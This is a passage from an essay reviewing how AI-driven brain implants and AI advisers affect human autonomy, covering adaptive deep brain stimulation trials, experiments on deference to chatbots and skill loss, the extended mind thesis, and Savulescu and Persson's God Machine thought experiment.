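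The copilot also limited what people could do with its help. It recognised small cubes and crosses, and moved the cubes to the crosses. Someone who wanted to knock the cubes over might have found the arm picking them up instead. According to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, copilots are promising because many everyday actions follow predictable patterns. They will therefore be least useful when someone wants to do something unusual, just as Harrell's language model is least useful when he says something unusual.

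These results come from people for whom the cap worked. Lee and colleagues tried it for a day with two other paraplegic volunteers, found too little usable signal from their attempted leg movements, and stopped testing with them. The researchers also knew which block was correct because they had chosen it. At home only the user knows what he wanted, so a copilot that smoothly fetches the wrong cup may look as successful as one that fetches the right cup.

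Engineers have long known that users may not prefer the arrangement that performs best. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes levels of shared control, from a device that only tells the user what its sensors detect to one that is largely autonomous. More automation can produce better results than direct control through a brain-computer interface (BCI), but *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users preferred to have more control. That preference may have been right if they valued moving the arm themselves as well as getting the object.

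### When a chatbot drafts the reply

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive Neuralink's implant, has ALS and cannot speak. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* reports that he has used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to draft replies to people on X, Musk's social network. This speeds up his conversations but makes it harder to tell what Smith means to say from what Grok suggests, a concern that Futurism takes from MIT Technology Review.

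Harrell's language model works from sounds he has tried to make, but a chatbot can supply the content of a message as well as its wording. Suppose Smith picks one of four drafts of a 40-word reply. At one bit per character, the reply contains about 200 bits of information, and his choice supplies two of them, or about 1%. That percentage is a poor measure of authorship, because a choice that carries little information can still decide a great deal, as when someone accepts a marriage proposal with a one-bit answer.

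It matters more whether Smith had something in mind before he saw the drafts. If he did, he can reject a draft that gets it wrong, but if he didn't, he may mistake the most fluent draft for his own opinion, as people in the Lund University experiment defended choosing a face they had not chosen.

Many people who can type let chatbots draft their emails. Smith has more reason than they do to accept a draft that isn't quite right, because writing his own takes him more effort. That doesn't necessarily mean he has lost autonomy overall. Without the chatbot, he might answer one person instead of several, and he may care more about keeping up those conversations than about choosing every word.

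### Stimulation that adjusts itself

Harrell and Smith can see what their devices produce, but the effects of deep brain stimulation (DBS) are harder to observe because it acts on the brain itself. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a pulse generator. For Parkinson's disease, the target is often the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. Continuous DBS runs at the same settings until the patient or a clinician changes them.

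Adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) adjusts the current automatically. In Parkinson's disease, the device measures brain waves of 13 to 30 cycles a second, known as the beta band, which tend to be stronger when symptoms are worse. A clinician sets an upper and a lower threshold. The device increases the current when beta activity rises above the upper threshold and reduces it when activity falls below the lower one. A simpler version uses a single threshold. The patient does not approve these changes and may not notice them.

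At each step, the device can depart from what the patient wants. It may respond to electrical interference as if it were brain activity. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a study of eight patients, reports that clinicians encountered this problem. Thresholds set at a clinic visit may suit the patient less well in the weeks that follow. Beta-band activity may also be a poor guide to how a particular patient feels.

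Adaptive DBS less clearly takes a choice away from the patient. Nobody chose the current from minute to minute under continuous stimulation either. People with Parkinson's disease also want much the same thing most of the day, which is to move easily without side effects. As long as the signal tracks that aim, the device carries out the patient's wishes.

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, a trial that enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on continuous DBS. Those who could tolerate both adaptive versions spent 30 days on each, in random order and without knowing which they had. They could then choose one to keep for another ten months. The researchers evaluated 40 people on the two-threshold version and 35 on the single-threshold one.

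Patients kept diaries of their "good time", the hours when their symptoms were under control and they had no troublesome involuntary movements. The trial tested whether adaptive DBS preserved most of this time. The researchers afterwards defined success as losing less than two hours of it a day, a standard that 91% of patients met with two thresholds and 79% with one. Because patients could lose good time and still count as successes, the result supports the claim that adaptive DBS is tolerable and works about as well as continuous DBS for many people, but not that it works better. Further analyses suggested that the two-threshold version gave patients more good time, but *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* confirms that the comparisons with continuous DBS were unblinded, so patients' hopes may have influenced their diaries.

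Patients seem to have liked adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS). The full title of a conference abstract, *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, states that 98% of participants chose to stay on it. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers as saying that more than two-thirds preferred it to their old settings. In the study of eight patients, six stayed on it, although only three showed a clear improvement when analysed individually. Both studies measured symptoms and well-being rather than autonomy, and Medtronic's *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA)* (2025) describes the larger one as the company's trial of its own product. Still, a patient who tries both kinds of stimulation and chooses the automatic one exercises a good deal of control over how she lives.

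### What the first patients said

Interviews can reveal things about control that a symptom diary leaves out. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 people who received an early epilepsy implant (*Embodiment and Estrangement*, 2017). Electrodes on the brain's surface recorded its activity, software learned the patterns that came before each patient's seizures, and a hand-held device warned of a coming seizure with lights and sounds. The implant never stimulated the brain and only gave advice, so the patient could take medication or get somewhere safe.

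Four of the six patients said the implant gave them more confidence or control. One could play cricket. Another, Patient 6, could take a bath safely and felt able to make decisions without worrying about the next seizure. She said the device "became me". Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as before.

Patient 3 had the opposite experience. She had never thought of herself as an epileptic, and the device was "always beeping and always red". Although nothing had overruled her, the constant information about her brain made her feel that she had no control over what she was going to do, and she became very depressed.

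Patient 6 also said that with the device she felt she could do anything and nothing could stop her. Gilbert and colleagues say she may have had a distorted view of her own abilities, and they point out that researchers cannot tell from interviews whether such feelings are accurate. She may have gained control over her life or only the feeling of it, though being able to bathe safely was surely a real gain.

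Some patients with deep brain stimulators have described feeling "like a machine" or an "electric doll", as Kamienski recounts in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*. These phrases often come up in arguments about AI and the brain, but the stimulators ran at fixed settings for most of their history. Gilbert and colleagues caution that it is unclear how findings from those older devices apply to closed-loop ones. The patients' reports show that electrical stimulation can leave people feeling estranged from their own actions even without AI.

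Samples this small can show that something happens, but not how often. Patient 3's case shows that an implant that only gives advice can make someone feel powerless. But even in a random sample, one case in six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. These six patients were not a random sample, because they had volunteered first for experimental surgery and then for an interview. Gilbert and colleagues say their findings do not generalise. Harrell's case likewise shows that a person can work full-time through an implant, but not that most people with ALS could.

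More interviews would help. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (Burwell, Sample and Racine, 2017) reviewed 42 articles on the ethics of these devices, and only 11 relied mainly on data about people's experiences or attitudes.

### The funeral

*Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* (Lavazza, 2018) has an earlier version of Richter's example of an implant that lifts a woman's mood at a funeral. There, the patient's stimulator treats her grief for a dear friend as worsening depression. She realises that she isn't really sad and that she has said or done something out of place, and the other mourners think she is cold.

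Lavazza built the story by extending a real case, and it concerns a treatment that hardly anyone has had. Lu and Miao class the evidence for closed-loop DBS in depression as exploratory and cite the rapid, lasting recovery of a single patient. But the story shows a difference from Parkinson's disease, since a tremor is always unwelcome, while people sometimes want to feel sad, as at a funeral. The device cannot distinguish grief from illness if the two produce similar signals.

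Continuous stimulation might also blunt her grief, but its strength would be the same whether or not she was grieving. The closed-loop device would increase stimulation because she had begun to grieve.

Rainey and Erden (2020), in *Correcting the Brain?*, trace the problem to timing. A driver can turn back if the trip was a bad idea, but someone with a closed-loop device chose a target state when clinicians calibrated it, and the software continuously enforces that choice. This makes it harder for her to change her mind, especially because the device affects the mind she would use to reconsider.

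A pause button would let her pause the device before a funeral, because she knows the date, but it would work less well for a phone call with terrible news. If the device responded quickly, she might never feel enough distress to want to pause it.

An easily accessible pause button could harm a woman with severe depression. She may believe that she deserves to suffer and switch the device off for that reason. When she was well, she might have asked her doctors to make it hard to switch off. That earlier decision would protect her autonomy, although it limits what she can do now. Rainey and Erden are right that closed-loop devices give a past decision power over the present, but some people have good reason to want that.

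### The soldier

Kamienski, a professor of security studies, considers closed-loop devices that would detect mental overload or anxiety in healthy soldiers and stimulate the brain to correct it. Armed forces do not have such devices yet, but the US Air Force has worked with a company on headphones that track attention, and another firm is developing a helmet system to monitor helicopter pilots. Kamienski expects the next stage to add stimulation, and he accepts that it could help soldiers cope with fatigue and avoid mistakes.

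Kamienski starts from a standard account on which people act autonomously when they act intentionally, understand what they are doing and are free from undue control. He grants that the device could not implant goals, so the soldier would still act intentionally, but he sees a problem with the other two conditions. She would not know what the algorithm had inferred from her brain or how it had adjusted her mind, and it could narrow the options that occurred to her while she still felt in charge. He compares this to autocorrect, which sometimes changes the meaning of a message before the writer notices. Consent beforehand would not solve this, because she could agree to use the device without being able to follow what it did from moment to moment.

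A psychiatrist whom Kamienski quotes prefers to compare the device to an electric bicycle, which senses that the rider is struggling and helps. Kamienski objects that a cyclist can feel the motor. He adds that people usually notice the effects of caffeine too.

The argument about understanding may set too high a standard for autonomy. If a soldier must understand every influence on her mind to be autonomous, she isn't autonomous without the device either. Exhausted people often misjudge how badly they are thinking, and nobody can trace what a sleepless night does to each of their decisions. A device that kept her alert might make her better able to follow her own reasoning.

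Kamienski is more convincing about emotion. Keeping a pilot awake does not change her reasons for acting, but reducing her anxiety may remove one of them. A soldier's unease might be the first sign that a street is too quiet or that an order is wrong. If she never feels it, she cannot decide whether to act on it, and she will not know that anything is missing. The funeral case raises the same problem, but here other people may also die because she did not feel uneasy.

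He also fears that these devices will push human thinking towards the statistical reasoning of AI, which favours whatever worked in the past, even though war requires responses to events that fit no pattern. His evidence comes from people who took advice from an AI system, which is very different from using a stimulator. A device that raises alertness when a signal crosses a threshold does not recommend tactics. The worry would be more serious if the implant also filtered what the soldier saw or suggested what to do.

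His last concern is responsibility. If the device misread a soldier's brain and she shot the wrong person, it would be hard to divide the blame between her, her commander and the manufacturer. An army could settle some of this in advance by keeping records of every adjustment, but she would still have to live with an act she might not recognise as her own. And a soldier under orders may not be free to refuse the device.

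### What users gain

But users also describe large gains. Once the cursor became available, Harrell used it for about two hours a day on his own computer, though he could have gone back to his interpreters or his head mouse at any time. He has judged that speaking at closer to ordinary speed is worth accepting a language model's guesses.

Independence also includes doing things for fun. A man with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) told researchers that he wanted most of all to fly a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* describes how he steered a virtual one around obstacle courses by attempting finger movements. He said or showed that he felt more able to do things, had fun and felt socially connected.

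Developers hope for similar results, although they have an interest in the success of their devices. *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* (van Stuijvenberg, Broekman and colleagues, 2024) reports group discussions with 19 people involved in implants for hearing, sight and speech. The participants wanted to help people for whom existing aids fail, and to replace yes-or-no systems with something closer to natural conversation. They considered accuracy necessary for authenticity as well as safety, because a speech implant that gets the words wrong misrepresents its user.

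Some features that developers call user-friendly would reduce the user's control. Developers working on hearing implants wanted the AI to run in the background without the user having to intervene. An experimental implant for blind people may go further. A camera films the scene in front of the user, and AI software may recognise it and choose settings that convey its most important parts to the brain. The user cannot see what the software leaves out. A blind person might gladly accept this because the alternative is to see nothing, but someone with good eyesight would have much less reason to let software decide what matters in a room.

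The same is true of the copilot. The paralysed man in the EEG study could not complete the arm task through the cap without it. The three unimpaired participants also did better with the copilot, but any of them could have moved the blocks by hand.

### Vetoes, visible settings and limits

Designers can give some control back to the user, most simply through a veto, such as Harrell's option to correct a sentence before he relies on it. A veto works when the user can see the machine's choice, has time to consider it and is not too tired to object. Speech implants meet the first two conditions fairly well. A user of adaptive DBS cannot veto each change, but she could review a week of changes with her doctor and reject the pattern.

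A decoder could make vetoes less tiring by marking the words where the language model overrode the brain signal. In "Tell them I'm late", "them" would appear in a different colour, and Harrell could check one word instead of four. He would have to rely on the system's estimate of its own uncertainty, which might be low even when a word was wrong.

Visible settings help in a similar way. A patient could see when and by how much her stimulator had changed the current, and compare that with how she had felt. But Patient 3's experience is a reason not to show every patient everything. It would be better to let patients choose how much they see and keep the full record for when they or their doctors need it. Family and friends can help too. Lavazza notes that DBS patients can become impulsive or start gambling without being able to assess the change in themselves, and the people around them may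 recognise it.

Limits on stimulation can work even if nobody notices a problem in time. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay that favours AI implants for patients under medical supervision, proposes that an algorithm should adjust the current only within a range that regulators have approved. Any attempt to go outside that range would trigger a clinical review. The manufacturer would also keep every version of the software so that doctors could restore an earlier one. These safeguards matter most for devices that keep learning, because their behaviour might drift unnoticed from what the trials tested. A simple threshold device is easier to check. But a limit on the current would not have helped the woman at the funeral, because her implant could have suppressed her grief with a safe level of current.

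The essay also suggests restricting commercial decoders to the brain areas that produce movement, unless the patient agrees to more. A device that reads only attempted speech or movement doesn't read private thoughts, and the essay compares it to a repaired wire between intention and action. Privacy is a good reason to prefer such devices, but Harrell's language model, unlike a wire, adds to the message.

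Lavazza proposes that every implant should detect and stop unauthorised attempts to read or change brain activity, and alert the user. For some devices, only the user or a legal representative would hold the keys to the data. This would protect people from hackers, whose interference they might otherwise mistake for a side effect. It would not have prevented his funeral case, because the device did what the patient had authorised, in a situation that neither she nor her doctors had considered when they set it up.

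He considers a stricter rule, under which an implant would belong to its user and nobody else could control it, even for repairs. But he concedes that users will always need experts to implant the device, keep it working and change its settings.

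## AI advisers and the loss of one's own judgement

An AI system can influence someone's decisions without acting directly on their brain. Drivers follow navigation apps, doctors consult software that suggests a diagnosis, and savers let "robo-advisers" plan their investments. Many people ask chatbots what to do about a job, an illness or a quarrel. Most of these advisers are tools rather than enhancements, but relying on them may weaken the user's own abilities.

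### The atrophy argument

People maintain their ability to reason by using it. Someone who gets ready-made conclusions from an AI adviser reasons less, so her ability will weaken, and she will come to need the adviser for decisions she could once have made alone. Erler and Müller trace this argument to a 2018 paper by John Danaher. If it is right, an adviser could improve every decision a person makes while making her worse at reaching decisions herself.

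Nyholm argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* that handing work to AI systems would hardly change people's basic potential for intelligence, which depends on how human brains evolved, but might stop them from developing that potential. This suggests that a child who grows up with an AI adviser has more to lose than a surgeon who gets one at 50, and that practice could repair some of the damage.

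One reply is that people don't value making every decision themselves. Erler and Müller imagine Theodore, who wants a comfortable retirement but doesn't want to learn how to invest. He can sensibly let a trusted adviser, human or artificial, manage his savings and spend his time on something he finds more rewarding. His investment skills will stay poor, but nobody should criticise him for that.

This seems right, but Theodore still needs enough judgement to pick a good adviser and to notice when it stops being good. Erler and Müller point out that a company could program its adviser to nudge users towards choices that suit the company. If Theodore knows nothing about investing, he might pay excessive fees for 30 years without finding out. They suggest certifying AI advisers, as some countries do with human ones, and relying on reviews by experts and other users. That would protect Theodore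 as long as the experts kept their own skills. If the certifiers also left their thinking to AI advisers, nobody could check the advice, so the reply works better for one person than for everybody.

### Why moral choices may be different

Erler and Müller accept that the reply is less convincing for moral choices. Someone who always deferred to an AI adviser on serious ethical questions, and could defend her choices only by repeating its explanation, would have failed to develop an important part of herself. Few people would say the same of Theodore for relying on AI advice about his pension.

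Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives a different reason. She argues that when people who already have obligations to those they decide about, such as judges and doctors, hand high-stakes decisions to an AI system, they risk degrading the dignity of the people affected as well as their own. This holds even if the system always agrees with human experts, so making it more accurate would not solve the problem. A prisoner, for example, may feel that he is owed a judge who has thought about what ten years in prison will do to him.

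There is also a case for letting an AI system judge what is right. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* describes the argument that, because engineers and insurers do better by trusting records of past failures than by trusting hunches, a system that never tires and gives everyone's interests equal weight might also do better at ethics. But we can't check a moral verdict the way an insurer checks its predictions, by counting claims, so it is harder to know when an adviser has earned our trust.

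Philosophers have proposed two different kinds of AI moral adviser. Suppose a woman promised her father that she would never put him in a care home, and he now has dementia and keeps leaving the gas on. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's adviser would work out what the values she had given it imply, using far more information than she could handle. If she had ranked safety above promises, it might recommend the care home. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers prefer an AI system that questions its user as Socrates did. It might ask what her father was afraid of when he asked for the promise, and whether she would blame a brother who broke it.

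The first adviser applies the daughter's own values, so it does not simply impose someone else's. But she may not know how she ranks safety and promises until she faces this choice, and working that out is a large part of moral reasoning. If the adviser treats her earlier ranking as settled, it does that work for her. The Socratic adviser leaves the work to her, which gives her practice, but it takes longer, and she may be exhausted. It is not neutral either. If it asked twenty questions about her father's safety and none about the promise, it would push her towards the care home, and she might be more confident that the conclusion was her own than if it had simply recommended the home.

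Either adviser would leave the final decision to her, unlike a machine that overrides people's choices. Erler and Müller therefore argue that even an adviser that gives verdicts need not replace her thinking, because she can study its reasons and reject them. They want AI advisers to justify every recommendation in detail.

Reasons can also persuade people to accept a bad verdict. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), researchers at the Russian bank Sberbank gave 165 people moral dilemmas along with answers that contradicted generally accepted norms. An AI model that explained its answers influenced people about as much as a human majority did. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people lied more for money after reading AI advice that encouraged dishonesty. Nobody forced them to take the advice, so the freedom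 to override an adviser may protect people less than Erler and Müller hope.

### How often people follow wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own. They contrast this with offloading, in which a person uses a tool for part of a task, such as a calculator for the arithmetic, but keeps reasoning about the whole.

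Their experiments used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which gave the right answer on some questions, chosen at random, and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer on the others.

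The first experiment had 359 participants, about a third of whom had no chatbot. The others consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether they would be more careful with something at stake. Some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. The table gives the percentage of questions that people answered correctly:

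| Experiment | No AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

The figure of 79.8% overstates how much people deferred, because many of them would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, but that average includes questions on which people never opened the chatbot. If we assume that everyone would otherwise have done as well as the group without AI, accuracy on the questions where they did consult it fell from about 46% to about 19%. The chatbot also raised people's self-rated confidence to 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

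With payment and feedback, people rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, up from 20%, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than they did with no AI. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy without changing the overall pattern. People who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and in the first experiment people who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer.

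Shaw and Nave acknowledge that it can be sensible to defer to a chatbot that is usually right. Their participants had no reason to suspect that the researchers had set this one up to make mistakes, and outside the laboratory they would probably have gained by following a chatbot. But the participants who received feedback could see its mistakes, and habit or convenience seems to have kept them from fully acting on what they learned.

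Good judgement also includes knowing when one doesn't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. They asked about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose an AI model that nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it. When the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as in many search engines, the rate of declining fell from 35% to 1%.

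People with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones. With no money at stake, they were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so using AI must have made some of them miss questions they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without. In another experiment, some people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before each question. Those with AI still declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without.

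Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was not reliable. But the participants didn't know that, and people with a film expert in the room would reasonably say "I don't know" less often. Several stronger AI models also answered most of the questions correctly, and the experiments don't show how people behave when the advice is usually good. They do suggest that people seldom notice when they have reached a question their adviser cannot answer. This supports Buijsman and colleagues' point that AI systems give users too little sign that they are failing.

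### What people can do once the adviser is gone

Following bad advice is not the same as losing a skill. To test for that, researchers have to take the adviser away.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. Some had a chatbot that already held the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". After 12 problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, while weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers.

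A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank, with chatbot users solving 71% of the final problems and people with no AI solving 77%. The difference in skipping was too small to rule out chance. The 61% of chatbot users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people with no AI. People chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

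Adults are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. The group without AI had practised on a dozen problems, while many in the other group had not, and some of those may have been annoyed at losing the AI's help. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to persist. Liu and colleagues have shown that a short spell of AI help can reduce effort and practice, but they have not shown whether years of it would weaken a skill.

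In a study of nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared two kinds of AI help in mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that pupils using an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam than pupils without AI. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes the second kind, a tutor that guided pupils through problems without solving them. It raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam results. The researchers assigned the two kinds of help, so keener pupils choosing the tutor can't explain the difference. These results give some support to Lara and Deckers, whose moral adviser also asks more than it answers, though a mathematics tutor can lead pupils towards agreed answers, which ethics often lacks.

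Professionals can also learn less when they use AI. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), software engineers who learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who learned without it, and they had not finished the learning task significantly faster.

Other experiments suggest that using AI can improve people's later performance without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who had been allowed to use AI then scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without it than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays unaided. Most of the students who used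 AI had asked it to explain things, and only 9% had mainly got it to write for them. Those 9% wrote better essays than average while they had AI, but their advantage was gone a week later.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm after the AI was removed, and less educated participants kept a modest part of their gains. Contractor and Reyes mention a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers already knew enough to learn from its drafts, while the junior lawyers could only accept them.

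Nearly all of these studies concern learning. The atrophy argument also predicts that people will lose skills they already have, and the evidence for this is weaker. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills, but that does not show that it is happening. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The clinics were not randomly assigned, so other changes, such as in patients or workload, might explain the fall.

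Buijsman and colleagues cite a study of auditors with similar experience, in which those who had worked mainly with decision-support software did worse at audit tasks. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI system for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. But weaker puzzlers may have been more likely to ask for help. Professionals who stop practising will probably lose some skill, since most skills fade without use, but nobody has yet measured how much of that loss AI causes or how quickly it could be reversed.

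### Whether the adviser could be part of the user's mind

All of these studies treat the person and the AI system as separate, and measure what the person can do alone. The extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998, challenges this separation.

In *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, Vold and Hernández-Orallo retell Clark and Chalmers's central example. Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers where it is. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down what he needs to know in a notebook and looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They say that if we would count a process as thinking when it happened inside someone's head, we should also count it when it happens outside. On this view, the notebook is part of Otto's mind, provided that it is a constant presence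 in his life, he can easily consult it, and he trusts its contents without hesitation.

Some critics say these conditions are too loose, since they might make a whole library, or everything a person reads online, part of that person's mind. Others say they leave out features of human memory that no notebook has. Many later defenders of the thesis no longer require an external aid to work like a brain. They ask instead whether the person and the aid are integrated closely enough to think together. This test suits AI systems better, because they are useful largely for doing what brains cannot.

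Erler and Müller apply the thesis to a moral adviser on Theodore's phone. He always has it with him, consults it regularly and accepts its advice at once. If the adviser is part of his mind, then its ethical reasoning is also his, and he is no more deferring to it than Inga defers to her memory.

The thesis would also change what the experiments on skill mean, because taking the chatbot away would be like testing Inga with part of her brain switched off. Vold and Hernández-Orallo define a cognitive extender as something whose whole benefit, or more, disappears when it is removed. That definition would cover a chatbot whose user does worse without it than she did before she had it. The thesis is a fair reason not to treat unaided performance as the only kind that counts. But unaided performance still matters, because people do lose access to their advisers and need skills of their own to notice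 bad advice.

Coin and Dubljević (2020), in *The Authenticity of Machine-Augmented Human Intelligence*, use the thesis to argue that mathematical knowledge gained through a brain-computer interface would be authentic, and that what a person did with it would be a real achievement. This is plausible if the device lets the person follow a proof and use its method on a new problem, but much less so if the device only supplies answers.

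Nyholm gives a good example of someone who only receives answers. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, and an employee placed its stones on the board. Suppose this man barely knew the rules. He would still have made moves that beat one of the world's best players, but it would be odd to say that he had become a great player himself. According to Nyholm, Karina Vold thinks that the more independently an AI system operates, the less sense it makes to call it part of the user's mind, and Chalmers has argued that ChatGPT may be too independent to count as part of it.

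Nyholm suggests asking whether the person deserves praise. We would not praise the man for beating Lee, so his own mind has probably not improved. The test helps to distinguish real ability from apparent ability, but it cannot determine what belongs to a mind, because nobody praises Inga for remembering an address even though her memory is part of her mind.

Clark argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that they now need to get better at judging when to trust the new tools. That is sensible advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the third condition, because a user who stops to ask whether the adviser is right no longer trusts it without hesitation.

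The thesis requires the kind of trust that critics of deference fear. The people who accepted a chatbot's wrong answers were closer to meeting the third condition than the people who checked them, and the better Theodore meets it, the less likely he is to catch a mistake. A defender could reply that we also accept our own memories automatically, and they are often wrong. But even if the adviser is part of Theodore's mind, it could still undermine his autonomy. The craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict is part of his mind, and it stops him from governing himself. We still have to ask whether the adviser leads Theodore to live by values he accepts.

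A commercial adviser also differs from Otto's notebook in who writes it. The notebook contains what Otto put there, and it stays the same until he changes it. A company can update Theodore's adviser overnight, so that on Tuesday it gives less weight to promises than it did on Monday, in the same friendly tone. If this means that the adviser was never constant enough to be part of his mind, then he has been deferring to a company's product all along. If it was part of his mind, then the company has altered his mind. Clark and Chalmers suggested asking whether interfering with an external aid amounts to an assault on the person, and by that test a routine software update could be one. Theodore could avoid both problems if he alone could change the adviser, as Otto alone changes his notebook.

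## A machine that blocks wrongdoing: the God Machine thought experiment

Theodore can ignore his adviser, however persuasive it is. Julian Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson imagined a machine that nobody could ignore in "Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine" (2012), an article that Vagena (2018) translated into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*. The machine changes people's minds instead of advising them, but only when they are about to do something terrible.

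The story is set in 2050. Scientists can alter the genes of human embryos so that each neuron responds to light from outside and emits a signal when it fires. A worldwide network collects the signals, and a self-teaching computer, the God Machine, uses them to track everyone's thoughts, desires and intentions. It can change any of these within nanoseconds, which makes it in effect a closed-loop device attached to the whole human race.

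When a man intends to commit murder and is certain to go through with it, the machine changes his mind without his noticing. He feels revulsion at the thought of killing an innocent person and attributes this to his moral education. The machine doesn't prevent minor lies or infidelities, and it rarely has to act, because most people have had treatment and training to strengthen their altruism and sense of justice. They know the machine exists, but not how often it intervenes.

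### What Savulescu and Persson conclude

Savulescu and Persson distinguish the God Machine from moral enhancement, which improves a person's motives. They imagine John, an Oxford mathematician who walks past the same beggar every day. After he starts taking a drug that helps him imagine other people's suffering, he gives her an apple. They argue that John is no less free than before, since he acts for a reason he can now see more clearly.

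Real drugs are much cruder than the God Machine. Savulescu and Persson cite experiments in which people trusted a partner with more money after a dose of the hormone oxytocin. But in hypothetical dilemmas, oxytocin also made people more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* likewise predicts that brain stimulation would shift only some moral decisions, which would leave people able to do wrong.

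The God Machine takes that ability away without improving anyone's motives. Savulescu and Persson reach a different conclusion about each of three groups:

- People with whom the machine never interferes remain free to be moral, because they choose to do right for their own reasons.
- People whom it blocks lose some freedom and autonomy, because it replaces their intention with another. Savulescu and Persson think that saving the victims justifies this.
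- People who chose to connect themselves keep their autonomy even when the machine blocks them, because it carries out their own earlier decision.

The case for connecting everyone, including people who refuse, needs four premises:

1. Someone who decides for her own reasons, without interference, decides freely, even if a machine would have stopped her from deciding otherwise.
2. The God Machine interferes only with people who are about to do grave wrong.
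3. The freedom to do grave wrong is worth less than the safety of the victims.
4. No more acceptable method would protect the victims as well.

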